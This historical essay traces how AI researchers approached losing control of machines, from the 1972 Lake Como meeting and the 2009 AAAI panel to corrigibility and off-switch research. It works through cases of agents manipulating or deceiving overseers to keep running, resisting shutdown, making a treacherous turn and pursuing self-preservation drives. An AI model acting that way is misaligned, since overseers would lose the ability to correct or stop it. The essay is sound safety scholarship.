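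William Olson, who ran the villa, wrote that besides "computerologists" the group badly needed "social anthropologists, political scientists, and philosophers". A psychologist, Jean Hayes Michie of Strathclyde University, was at the villa. She was married to the organiser, who insisted that she was a "bona fide member" of the conference. Olson accepted this reluctantly, but still listed her with the participants' wives as a non-conferee. Green's outline of the discussion leaves her out, so nobody can now tell what she contributed.

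### What the group feared

Green's unpublished outline is the main record of the ten men's discussion. Three of the risks in it are versions of the control problem. People might lose their freedom by handing decisions to machines, or lose control because they couldn't understand the systems they had built. Autonomous networks running a city might also disregard human values. The group also worried about how people would use the machines. They might help "political megalomaniacs" or give democratic governments better tools for watching, persuading and coercing their citizens, and there might be cut-throat competition between countries.

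The outline also mentions people merging with intelligent machines to form "mixed societies". Green listed this as "controversial as to whether good or bad" rather than as a risk. Powell takes this classification as a sign of how much the group valued unrestricted research, but Green might equally have been recording a real disagreement.

The participants suggested that the state could guard against the megalomaniacs by monitoring and controlling access to large databases. To prevent loss of control, they proposed the research on program-understanding programs that they never took further. They also suggested that machine intelligence itself might help by checking new policies before anyone adopted them.

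Michie also tried to measure opinion by giving everyone two copies of a questionnaire, one for the first day and one for the last. Comparing the two would show whether the discussion had changed anyone's mind. He asked when machines would match an adult human, on a scale from five to fifty years, whether human intellectual life would waste away or improve, and whether there was a significant risk of an "ultimate 'take-over'". Powell doesn't report the ten men's answers, though Michie later put the same questions to a larger sample of computer scientists.

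### The case for waiting

At the end the group signed a joint conclusion. They agreed that computing and automation were already having increasingly important social consequences. But they said machine intelligence would need more time before it was "developed to any significant degree", and they didn't commit anyone to do anything in the meantime.

McCarthy's remark that it was "too early to speculate" is the best-known quotation from the meeting. It comes from a 2016 book by the philosopher Margaret Boden, the history in which she mistakenly wrote that he refused to attend. Powell corrected that mistake but took the quotation from the same page, so the exact wording depends on an account that was wrong about where McCarthy was. The attitude is well documented. Balfour wrote to Michie that he wasn't sure the time was right for such an exercise, and Olson described similar doubts in the group.

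McCarthy had told Michie in April 1972 what he intended to say. He thought it was probably possible to write programs more intelligent than people in every way, and that this might take five years or five hundred. He didn't expect robots to want freedom or power, because somebody would have to program them to want either. He thought it would be easier and better to build machines that told people how to achieve their goals within stated limits.

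McCarthy made one exception for systems that improved themselves in ways their makers didn't understand, which he thought might be dangerous. If a machine was built to get its designer to press a reward button, controlling the designer might be easier than pleasing him. McCarthy considered the existing work of this kind too primitive to be a danger. He thought policy on human-level AI could wait until people understood it well enough to build it, and then they could ask the machine what each policy would lead to. He doubted that the conference would be much use.

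The reward-button example is a more precise statement of the control problem than anything in Green's list of risks, and it weakens McCarthy's argument. His plan depended on people understanding general AI by the time they could build it, but he had just described another way of building it that wouldn't give them that understanding. Deep learning turned out to be much closer to that other way. His plan to ask the machine for advice has the same trust problem as Good's 1982 suggestion.

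McCarthy was right about the machines of 1972, though. They endangered nobody, and nobody could have tested a safeguard on a system that didn't yet exist. But he had stated the reward button problem clearly enough for someone to start working on it with pencil and paper, as a problem about a machine that maximises a signal its designer controls.

### The Lighthill report and the question of motive

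While Michie was preparing his meeting, James Lighthill was reviewing British AI research for the government. Lighthill was an applied mathematician who held Newton's old chair at Cambridge. He recommended moving money away from "building robots" and toward biomedical and industrial applications, and he was especially critical of Michie's work. He submitted his report in 1972, and the Science Research Council published it the next year. The report led to serious funding problems for Michie.

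Michie knew that trouble was coming. In February 1972 he wrote that Lighthill should either "be for us" or "get with it", and he tried to put Lighthill in touch with American researchers who might change his mind. Powell argues that this threat probably affected the agenda for Lake Como. In April 1971 Michie had written only about dangers, but Green's 1972 outline gives roughly equal weight to dangers and benefits. The benefits include help for artists and composers, a richer mental life for ordinary citizens, and a "major (overwhelming)" contribution to science. Michie was about to lose his funding, so he had an obvious reason to make sure that a report on his field mentioned its benefits.

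The letters, the two descriptions of the agenda and the dates are in the archives. Powell infers the link between them, writing only that the Lighthill report "might have influenced" Michie's priorities. She is less cautious in her broader conclusion, where she calls the claim that 1972 was too early "disingenuous" and says that threats to funding and the researchers' own political speculation about the future motivated it.

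The evidence for this is mixed. People who fill a page with forecasts of tyranny and cut-throat competition evidently don't think it is too early to speculate, but they may have sincerely thought it was too early to act, and McCarthy had given his reasons for thinking so beforehand. The funding motive also fits some of the ten much better than others, because Lighthill's review concerned British research and most of the participants worked for American or Japanese institutions. Powell mentions that money for basic research was also drying up in the United States, but she doesn't show that the Americans at the villa were thinking about this.

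Michie's behaviour also fits the theory poorly. If fear for their grants had kept researchers quiet, he should have been the quietest, because he had more to lose from Lighthill than anyone else there. Yet he was the one who wanted to continue. Powell herself says that further research is needed to learn how funding and ideology combined in each participant's case.

### Michie's attempts at a sequel

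Against Balfour's advice, Michie asked for the £4,000 for a longer study, and admitted that the group had treated social and political questions only "superficially" at the villa. He tried to bring the group back together on Spetsai in Greece, and this time he also invited people from outside AI, the Oxford historian Michael Hurst and the Labour minister Shirley Williams. He separated the planned conference from the regular Machine Intelligence Workshop, partly because the researchers who attended the workshop weren't interested.

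His three attempts failed because he couldn't find enough money or participants. By the mid-1970s he was writing about the subject mostly to Balfour, the banker. In 1977 he raised it at a workshop in Leningrad, and sometime before 1984 he proposed an undergraduate course at Edinburgh that would cover the social implications of AI.

This is the most informative part of Powell's study for explaining the delay. A researcher with a secure place in the field kept asking his colleagues to continue the discussion, which would have required little of them. They kept declining because they had other things to do, and few seem to have argued that he was wrong.

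### The AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009

By 2008 the people talking most about superhuman machines were outside mainstream AI research. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had attracted a large following with his forecasts of a "singularity", when machines more intelligent than people would rapidly transform the world. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), a New York Times article, he said he had felt that "sooner or later we would have to make some sort of statement". He compared the enthusiasts' ideas to the Rapture, the belief among some Christians that believers will suddenly be taken up to heaven.

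Horvitz appointed a panel of 25 researchers, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI's web page for the panel lists some of the field's best-known researchers, including Tom Mitchell, Sebastian Thrun and Andrew Ng. The panel's instructions cited Good's intelligence explosion by name and included a request for a "review and response" to concerns about losing control of intelligent machines. The members worked by email and phone for several months, and then 19 of them met for two days at Asilomar.

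The chairs published their findings that August in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009). The panel had divided into three subgroups. One, under Milind Tambe, studied shorter-term challenges and asked for more research on privacy, on machines that can explain their reasoning, and on smooth transfers of control between people and automated systems. Its members also imagined computer viruses that learn about their victims over a long period before striking, and advised working on defences before any criminal tried such an attack.

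David Waltz's subgroup on ethics and law asked who would be liable when an autonomous system made an expensive, unforeseen mistake, and what would happen to people who lived with machines that appeared to care about them but felt nothing.

The subgroup on "Pace, Concerns, Control", led by David McAllester, considered the questions that Good and Wiener had raised. Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The subgroup suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely, sharing "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists", and directing attention to shorter-term problems that people could act on.

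But the panel also wanted technical research. Its members agreed that better methods for understanding and verifying everything a complex system might do would be valuable. Some recommended properly defining "intelligence explosion" and distinguishing its different kinds, so that researchers could work out how likely and how dangerous each was.

There is some tension between the research and the reassurance, because it is hard to be confident that something is unlikely before anyone has defined it. The chairs mention the rationale for scientists' comfort but don't explain it. The closest they come is a remark about the speed of progress, which AI scientists themselves found "somewhat disappointing". Slow progress is a reason to expect general AI to arrive late, but it has no bearing on whether people could control it once it arrived.

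### A dissenting chairman

A summary written by two chairs can also hide disagreement. In his July 2009 blog post *The Singularity*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2009) described a conversation with McAllester. McAllester wouldn't commit to a date, but he said the singularity could happen within the next couple of decades and would definitely happen eventually. First, people would be able to converse easily with computers, which they would notice when automated help lines became helpful. The "AI Chain Reaction", his name for Good's intelligence explosion, would follow. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, quotes a newspaper report that he considered this an "incredibly dangerous scenario".

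McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on control, thought that an intelligence explosion was certain to happen sooner or later, while the panel's published view was sceptical. The word "overall" allows for his disagreement, but the interim report gives no other sign of it. Six panelists presented the study at the main international AI conference that July. The programme, IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), lists the chairs of the two other subgroups among them but not McAllester, though he may just have been busy.

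The New York Times gave its readers a different impression again. Its article began with scientists, "impressed and alarmed", debating whether there should be limits on research, and Horvitz suggested that some work might have to be done in a high-security laboratory. The chairs' report a few weeks later proposed neither. Mitchell told the newspaper that the meeting had changed his thinking, though the issue he now wanted to speak out about was how much personal data companies and others were collecting.

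### Why the chairs rejected the comparison with 1975

Asilomar was already famous for a 1975 meeting where molecular biologists discussed recombinant DNA, the newly invented technique of moving genetic material from one organism to another. They had stopped certain experiments because they feared releasing something harmful, and at the meeting they agreed on guidelines that allowed the research to continue.

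Horvitz and Selman chose the site partly for this association, though mainly, they said, because it was "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". They shared the biologists' aim of social responsibility and hoped to write something as clear as the 1975 report, but they insisted that "the symbolism stops there". The biologists had faced an urgent problem during a moratorium, after a rapid series of discoveries, whereas AI had progressed steadily and rather slowly. Some panelists thought that only non-experts felt any urgency, stirred up by books and films about the singularity.

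But Paul Berg, who had organised the 1975 meeting, told The New York Times that scientists should engage the public before opinions hardened, as they had over genetically modified food. By that logic, slow progress was a reason to start early, since there was still time to talk calmly.

Selman returned to the comparison about five years later in a set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*. He described the 2009 meeting as "modeled after" the biologists' one, which endorses the comparison more strongly than anything he and Horvitz wrote at the time. He also gave a different reason why the comparison fails. The DNA experiments posed an immediate risk to the researchers and the public, and the biologists could greatly reduce it by containing the experiments physically and banning some of them. AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but restricting the underlying technology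 would be much harder, because the same methods are also used to drive cars and trade shares.

The argument from containment is much better than the argument from slow progress, which was already out of date when Selman made his slides. It would apply however fast the field moved, and it makes the AI problem look harder than the biologists' problem, whereas the chairs had originally presented the AI problem as less pressing.

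### Why Selman thought opinion had changed

Selman recalled a general feeling in 2009 that the subject needed careful study, with "no high urgency for immediate action". The warnings had come from outside AI, and the panelists found them alarmist. Five years later, he believed a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

The main cause Selman gave was that machines had begun to see and hear. For fifty years, researchers had built programs that could plan and reason, but they assumed that someone would supply a description of the surroundings. He said that even Stanley, the self-driving car Thrun's team built in 2005, drove "blind". Once deep learning made perception work, engineers could combine it with decades of existing techniques. He also mentioned the large sums companies such as Google and Facebook were now spending.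 He admitted that researchers had not expected this progress and that many had moved away from neural networks.

Between 2009 and 2014, researchers came to expect the control problem to matter sooner, but Selman's account includes no new argument about it, and Good's case had not changed. If Selman is right, researchers had judged the warnings largely by how far off general AI seemed. His evidence is only his own impression of his colleagues, but he had helped write down their earlier, calmer view. In 2015, many AI researchers signed an open letter calling for research on safe and beneficial AI, which fits his impression.

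Memories of the panel changed too. Barbara Grosz, a panel member, summarised its findings in conference slides, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2015). She included technical surprises that might cause a jump in capabilities, and gave deep learning as the example. The interim report doesn't mention deep learning, and Selman said the advance was unexpected, so she probably added the example with hindsight. She also listed disagreements within the field about loss of control, which the chairs had barely hinted at in 2009.

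In 2012 a book on the singularity reprinted the interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, with comments. One commenter, Itamar Arel, an AI researcher outside the panel, did mention deep machine learning, which he called a promising niche. He thought the report reflected the field's disappointment at not having had a breakthrough, and he warned that dismissing the possibility of human-level machines might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". The reprint kept the chairs' original sentence saying that the panel had not yet issued its final report.

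Other panelists stayed sceptical but became more willing to study the danger. In 2015 Horvitz and another panel member, Tom Dietterich, published *Rise of Concerns About AI*, which gave the kind of reason for scepticism that was missing in 2009. They argued that an intelligence explosion runs counter to what is known about computational complexity, the study of how much work a problem requires as it gets larger. For some problems the work grows so fast that even a much better designer soon stops making progress, which would be a reason to expect Good's explosion to level off. But they granted that significant jumps might still occur, and a machine that levels off well above human ability would be enough for Good's argument.

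Dietterich and Horvitz also observed that nobody had yet done formal work to explore the possibility deeply. Members of their panel had recommended such work six years earlier.

### The One Hundred Year Study

Horvitz was more successful than Michie at keeping the discussion going. He decided that a single panel couldn't settle the questions it had raised, and early in 2014 he proposed a century-long programme to Stanford University. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) described a standing committee with rotating members that would appoint a new panel every five years to assess the state of AI and its effects on society. Stanford would keep an archive so that later panels could learn from earlier ones.

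He listed 18 topics, including loss of control. He asked whether it was possible, how it might come about, and what research would help people understand and prevent it. He also wrote that people's anxieties "need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted", and that studies could reduce them by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible or by finding ways to make them less likely. Under another topic, he asked whether anxiety about losing control might slow or stop valuable research. So from the beginning the study was meant both to investigate the danger and to reassure people about it, and these purposes could conflict if the danger turned out to be real and hard to prevent.

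The first panel didn't get that far. Grosz and Stone (2018) recalled in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* that the committee had expected several years to prepare, but within months AI was attracting so much public attention that they had to hurry. The panel's 17 members drafted the sections of their report in one intensive day in February 2016 and published it that September. It covered eight areas of life in North American cities up to 2030, including transport, health care and employment, and left out military uses.

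The panel also left out general AI. Its members concentrated on systems built for particular tasks and deliberately gave little weight to views they considered too optimistic or too pessimistic. Two years later Grosz and Stone, who had chaired the committee and the panel, wrote that a general-purpose AI capability "remains science fiction". They warned readers not to assume that a technology able to help drive a car could also fold laundry. This accurately described the products of the time, but it was a poor reason for a hundred-year study to postpone considering general AI.

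### Comparing the two meetings

The two groups asked for much the same technical work. The 1972 group asked for programs that could understand other programs, and the 2009 group asked for methods for understanding and verifying everything a complex system might do. Neither request was fanciful, since researchers were already working on program verification for other reasons. But neither group assigned anyone to do the work or found money for it.

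The 2009 panel doesn't seem to have known about the 1972 meeting at Lake Como. Horvitz and Selman took the biologists' 1975 meeting as their model and didn't mention that AI researchers had met three years earlier. Boden attended the 2009 meeting at Asilomar and later wrote the short account of Lake Como that Powell corrected. If the panelists had known about the 1972 meeting, they might have asked what had happened to its recommendations, and perhaps taken more care over who would carry out their own.

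The two meetings began for different reasons. Michie was worried and had trouble interesting his colleagues, while Horvitz thought outsiders were too worried and the field owed them an answer. This helps explain why the 2009 group's recommendations included reassuring the public, whereas the 1972 group kept its list of dangers in an unpublished outline.

The field had probably grown more interested by 2014, but money is a simpler explanation for part of the difference in what followed the two meetings. One determined person with enough money can keep a discussion going for years without many colleagues joining in. Michie needed £4,000 from somebody else. Horvitz seems to have helped pay for the One Hundred Year Study himself, since the memo in which he set it out appears in Grosz's slides as the "donors'" memo. Four of the seven people on the study's first standing committee had also served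 on his 2009 panel, as had the chairman of the first study panel.

The two meetings show that some leading AI researchers had thought about losing control of their machines. They are much weaker evidence of what the field as a whole believed, because each organiser chose the guests, and Michie mostly chose people he already knew. Different guests might have produced quite different results. A group that included Good and Weizenbaum in 1972 might have refused to sign such a mild conclusion, and even the panel Horvitz chose included McAllester, whose view of the singularity the chairs left out of their summary.

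## From philosophical argument to technical problem, 1993 to 2020

By 2009 people had been writing about the long-term future of AI for half a century, yet members of the AAAI panel still recommended that somebody define "intelligence explosion". Most of that writing gave technical researchers nothing to work on. To start, they need a system they can build or model, a quantity they can measure or calculate, and a test that might prove them wrong. The test can be an experiment or, in mathematics, a search for a counterexample that would refute the proposal. The claim that machines may escape human control supplies none of these. Wiener's bottle factory example comes much closer, since a researcher can model a factory and count the unsold bottles.

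An argument that falls short of this standard can still be right, but a graduate student who fully accepted it wouldn't know what to work on.

### The intelligence explosion, from Vinge to Chalmers

In March 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, spoke at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterward. He based this mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Because enthusiasts had been promising such things for decades, he gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

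As of 2026, that forecast has four years left. It is the most testable claim in the paper, but it doesn't help anyone improve the outcome. Vinge mainly argued that precautions to control superhuman machines would fail. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested confining such machines, physically or by built-in rules, so that people could examine their results safely. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. For every hour the masters experience, the prisoner has about 114 years to come up with "helpful advice" that happens to set him free. He also thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favor the dangerous machines.

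Researchers could have tested part of that last claim on the programs of the day by adding a rule and measuring how much ability the program lost, but Vinge didn't suggest it. The projects he listed for computer science departments were all about using computers to make people more capable. One was to let teams of a human and a computer enter chess tournaments. This project had nothing to do with controlling the computer, but it did have a system, a quantity and a test, since researchers could see whether the team beat the computer playing alone.

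The philosopher David Chalmers later gave the argument a more careful form. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, a long article in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, divided it into three premises:

- There will be machines at least as intelligent as an average human.
- Soon after that, there will be machines more intelligent than any human.
- Soon after that, there will be machines as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

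Each premise holds only if nothing intervenes, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop the research. Chalmers allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, but would have been surprised to see it within thirty years.

Opponents can now see exactly which premise they have to deny. But the argument also assumes a measure that assigns an intelligence value to any system, and Chalmers adopted this assumption as a simplification without supplying the measure. In his example, each machine takes two years of its own time to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. To an outside observer, the generations take 2 years, then 1, then ½, and so on, so infinitely many would take 4 years in total if physical limits didn't stop the process first. The sum is correct, but nobody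 can check the assumption behind it without knowing what "10% more intelligent" means.

Chalmers also complained that philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers had shown little interest in the subject, though one might have expected it to interest them. Few had appreciated Good's article when it came out, he wrote, and the later discussion took place mostly in Internet forums, popular books and workshops run by the Singularity Institute, a small independent organization. He suspected that the idea's speculative flavor had put academics off, which he thought was a shame. He listed a few exceptions, though not the previous year's AAAI panel. They included Hans Moravec, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Douglas Hofstadter, who had organized symposia at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000.

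The article got the attention Chalmers wanted, at least from people who write for philosophy journals. In *The Singularity: A Reply to Commentators*, Chalmers (2012) thanked commentators for 26 contributions. But the argument was no easier for a programmer to work on than Vinge's version had been.

### Arguments about a machine's goals

Other writers concentrated on what a powerful machine would try to do, which turned out to be much easier to express in mathematics. Eliezer Yudkowsky had begun with the intelligence explosion, and in 1996 he extrapolated from computer hardware to predict a singularity by 2021, an estimate he later withdrew. In 2001 the Singularity Institute, which he had helped found, published his book-length *Creating Friendly AI*. It proposed that a machine should treat what its programmers tell it about its goals as evidence about the right goals, since the programmers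 might be mistaken. Yudkowsky described this design in prose, without an algorithm to run or a theorem to check.

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", reached more academics because Oxford University Press published it in a collection on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited. Yudkowsky warned readers against picturing an AI as a kind of human. He argued that a powerful machine would by default preserve whatever preferences it had, and that a safe one could help prevent other disasters. The chapter is about AI in general and doesn't propose a particular system to test.

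Bostrom's 2003 paper "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence" came out in a volume from an institute for systems research and cybernetics. It describes a superintelligent machine that is told to make paperclips and converts the Earth, then parts of space, into paperclip factories. The example is similar to Wiener's bottle factory, but with a far more capable machine. Paperclips are easy to count, so measuring the goal wasn't the difficulty, but no machine in 2003 could plan on anything like that scale.

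Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) named two ways a superintelligent machine could go wrong. In a "perverse instantiation", the machine achieves its goal as stated but in a way that violates its programmers' intentions. In a "treacherous turn", it does what its programmers want only until it is powerful enough to avoid correction.

Engineers had already seen small examples of the first. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes one from 2002, in which two researchers used simulated evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the winning designs used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. The researchers could study this failure because the system was real and its output was measurable. A treacherous turn is much harder to test for, because a machine waiting for its chance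 would pass every early test, just as a safe one would.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro came closest to a technical claim. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), which appeared in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence in February 2008, argued that a machine with a harmless goal could still do harm. His short accompanying talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), used the example of a robot built to play chess.

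Omohundro began with a result from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, spending money without ending up better off. The only way to rule out every loss of this kind is to act as if one were maximizing expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Omohundro expected that a machine able to rewrite itself would remove the flaws that cause such losses. A chess-playing robot, for example, would then protect its utility function, since a future version with different goals would play less chess. It would also protect itself, because it could not play chess if it were switched off. And it would try to acquire energy and materials, since having more of them makes almost any goal easier to achieve.

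Chess programs have never behaved this way, because their goals cover only positions on a board, and an off switch isn't part of any position. Omohundro was talking about systems powerful enough to model the effects of their actions in the world, and he had none to show his audience. But he had made a definite claim, that being switched off lowers a system's expected utility, which theorists could study without building a robot.

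Few AI researchers studied long-term consequences at first. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalled expecting people to answer that this was a problem and they should work out how to design safe systems. Instead, some members of his audiences stood up, red in the face, and screamed at him, though his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the argument.

### A planner that avoids harm

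Technical work on a related problem had existed since 1994, when Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington presented *The First Law of Robotics*, subtitled "a call to arms", at the main American AI conference. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Before anyone released autonomous agents into the world, Weld and Etzioni (1994) wanted a credible method for making the agents obey this rule, which a computer could carry out in a reasonable time.

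Their examples were modest. A construction robot fills a pothole as instructed but leaves its steamroller in the middle of the highway. A software agent told to free up disk space deletes irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up.

They worked with a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the current state of the world to a goal. To this they added two kinds of instruction. The first, "dont-disturb", forbids the agent to make a condition false at any point in the plan. If W₀ is the world at the start and W₁ to Wₙ are the worlds after each of n actions, then

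if C is true in W₀, C must be true in every one of W₁, …, Wₙ.

The second, "restore", lets the agent disturb things temporarily as long as it cleans up:

if C is true in W₀, C must be true in Wₙ, unless the goal itself requires otherwise.

Both refer to the state of the world when the agent receives its order. An agent that must not make a user's files public doesn't have to hide a file that was already public. This prevents contradictions, because an agent can comply with any set of "dont-disturb" rules by doing nothing.

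Suppose the rule says that every document must either be on a backup tape or still exist on the disk, and the planner is considering deleting a file called paper.tex. It compares each effect of the action with the rule and finds that deletion breaks the rule if the file isn't on tape. It then has four options:

- *Disavow* the problem, if the effect was already true at the start. It wasn't, since the file exists.
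- *Confront* it, if the effect happens only under some condition that the planner can prevent. Deletion has no such condition.
- *Evade* it by making the rest of the rule true, in this case by copying the file to tape first.
- *Refuse* the action and look for another way to free up space.

If the only way to obey the user is to break a "dont-disturb" rule, the agent disobeys. A "restore" rule is weaker, and the agent will break it if a direct order conflicts with it.

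Weld and Etzioni also worked out some of the computing time that safety rules require. Comparing an action with a rule is fast, taking time proportional to the number of the action's effects multiplied by the length of the rule. But nobody could say in general how a rule would affect the planner's search time. It might speed up the search by eliminating options, or it might make a safe plan so hard to find that the search never ended. Vinge had argued a year earlier that safe rules would make machines uncompetitive, and this kind of measurement could have helped test his claim.

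The planner protects only what its rules cover, so a user who forgets to mention the documents loses them. It also assumes that the agent knows everything relevant about the world, nothing changes unless the agent changes it, and every action has a predictable effect. Weld and Etzioni listed these limits themselves. They also considered the other half of Asimov's law, preventing people from harming themselves, and guessed that users would find it "extremely annoying".

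Weld and Etzioni's work also doesn't address the control problem directly, because their planner has no action that would edit its own rules and so can't resist correction. But it shows that researchers in 1994 could take a vague word like "harm", define part of it, and find out what trade-offs the definition involved. Researchers could probably have done this somewhat earlier, since Weld and Etzioni cite a 1988 doctoral thesis as a precursor. By about 1990, "too early" was no longer a good reason to put off this kind of safety research.

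Weld and Etzioni's call to arms seems to have drawn little response. In 2009 they republished the paper, with the same subtitle, in a volume on the safety of multiagent systems. Neither "Corrigibility" (2015) nor "The Off-Switch Game" (2016), the best-known paper on off switches, cites it. Neglect may not be the whole explanation, because the planner needs a written list of every effect of every action, and the field was moving toward systems that learn from data and have no such list.

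### The machine that resists correction

Omohundro's example of a chess robot supplies a motive missing from Good's 1970 story about a machine that chooses its own operators. Nobody has to give such a machine a desire to survive, because almost any goal gives it a reason to avoid being switched off.

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) begins with a similar scene, in which someone sits in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, pointed out that this only gives the AI the extra task of taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. He suggested making the AI indifferent instead.

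In January 2015 he and three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as the Singularity Institute was by then called, presented a fuller analysis at an AAAI workshop in Austin, Texas. Soares and colleagues called a system "corrigible" if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. They reduced the problem to three steps. An agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. They wanted a utility function with five properties:

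- The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing it.
- It has no incentive to get it pressed.
- Any new agents it builds also obey the button.
- Otherwise, it does its normal work as well as it can.

The simplest idea is to give the agent one score for its normal work and another for shutting down after someone presses the button. The problem is that the agent can sometimes score higher by manipulating the programmers. As an invented example, suppose the work is worth 10, shutting down is worth 2, and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. If the agent acts honestly, its expected score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. Suppose it can cut that chance to 10% by deceiving the programmers, but the effort reduces the value of its work from 10 to 9. Its expected score is then 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3. Raising the value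 of shutdown to 20 creates the opposite problem. Acting honestly then gives an expected score of 15, but using the same effort to frighten the programmers into pressing the button 90% of the time gives 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9.

Setting the two values equal, at 10 each, removes both temptations. But the value of the work changes as the agent acts, so a fixed number won't stay equal for long. Soares and colleagues therefore adapted Armstrong's indifference method and added a correction to the shutdown score:

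correction = (expected value of the work if nobody presses the button) − (expected shutdown score if somebody does).

The agent now expects the same value whether or not anyone presses the button, and won't accept even a tiny loss to influence the programmers' decision in the ways just described. It also shuts down when they press the button.

The proof that this works also shows why it fails. Both cases now have the value the work would have if nobody pressed the button, so the agent plans as though nobody ever will. Suppose it writes software for heavy machinery, and making the machinery obey the button would take slightly longer. The agent won't do this, however small the delay.

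The agent may also use the button to avoid bad news. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if the coin lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5 on average. If the agent builds a small arm that presses its own button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The value "if nobody presses the button" then rises to 10, so the agent builds the arm. An agent that can't reach its own button might do something destructive after every disappointment to make the programmers press it.

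They considered two easier remedies and rejected both. The first was to penalize deception, which they thought would only lead the machine to look for kinds of deception the penalty didn't cover. They compared the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. The second was to make the machine uncertain about its goal. They imagined an agent programmed to maximize people's internal satisfaction. It may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and will investigate, but it will still resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people.

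The paper ends without a solution, and its authors didn't expect anyone to attach their button to a real machine. Philosophers and decision theorists still work on the problem. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), for example, proposes giving a machine the goal of being shut down, so that it would switch itself off if it ever escaped human control. The paper argues that the risk of the machine manipulating people into pressing the button is not so serious.

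### The off-switch game

A group at the University of California, Berkeley returned to the idea of uncertainty in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). The paper begins with Alan Turing's suggestion, in a 1951 radio talk, that people might keep machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". The group wanted to know when a machine would let people switch it off.

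In the game, a robot is considering an action but doesn't know exactly how valuable it would be to a human. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let her decide whether to switch it off. The robot aims to get the best result for the human, and she knows more than it does about what she wants.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. (These numbers are an illustration and aren't from the paper.) The robot compares its options:

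- Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a human who always judges correctly is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because she allows the good action and stops the bad one.

So the robot does best by leaving the switch alone, because she will press it only when the robot is about to make a mistake. If she decided by tossing a coin, deferring would be worth only half of 4, and the robot would do better to ignore her.

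Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whichever kind of action it is. Deferring is then worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.2 × (−20) × *e* = 8 − 12*e*.

This equals 4, the value of acting at once, when *e* = 1/3. The robot should defer if it thinks the human is wrong less than a third of the time, and disable the switch if it thinks she is wrong more often.

The threshold depends heavily on how confident the robot is. If it puts the chance of a good outcome at 99%, acting at once is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so it stops deferring once the human's error rate passes about 2%. If it is completely certain, it stops deferring if there is any chance of human error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that not deferring is sometimes right, as when a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

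They used a different model of human error, in which people mostly make mistakes when little is at stake. This makes deferring more attractive, because the human rarely allows a disaster. They also found that making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem alone, since it would then keep asking about everything and be of little use. The more actions the robot has to choose from, the more usefulness it loses. A follow-up, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), restated the problem as a game in which nature first picks the action's value and only the human sees it.

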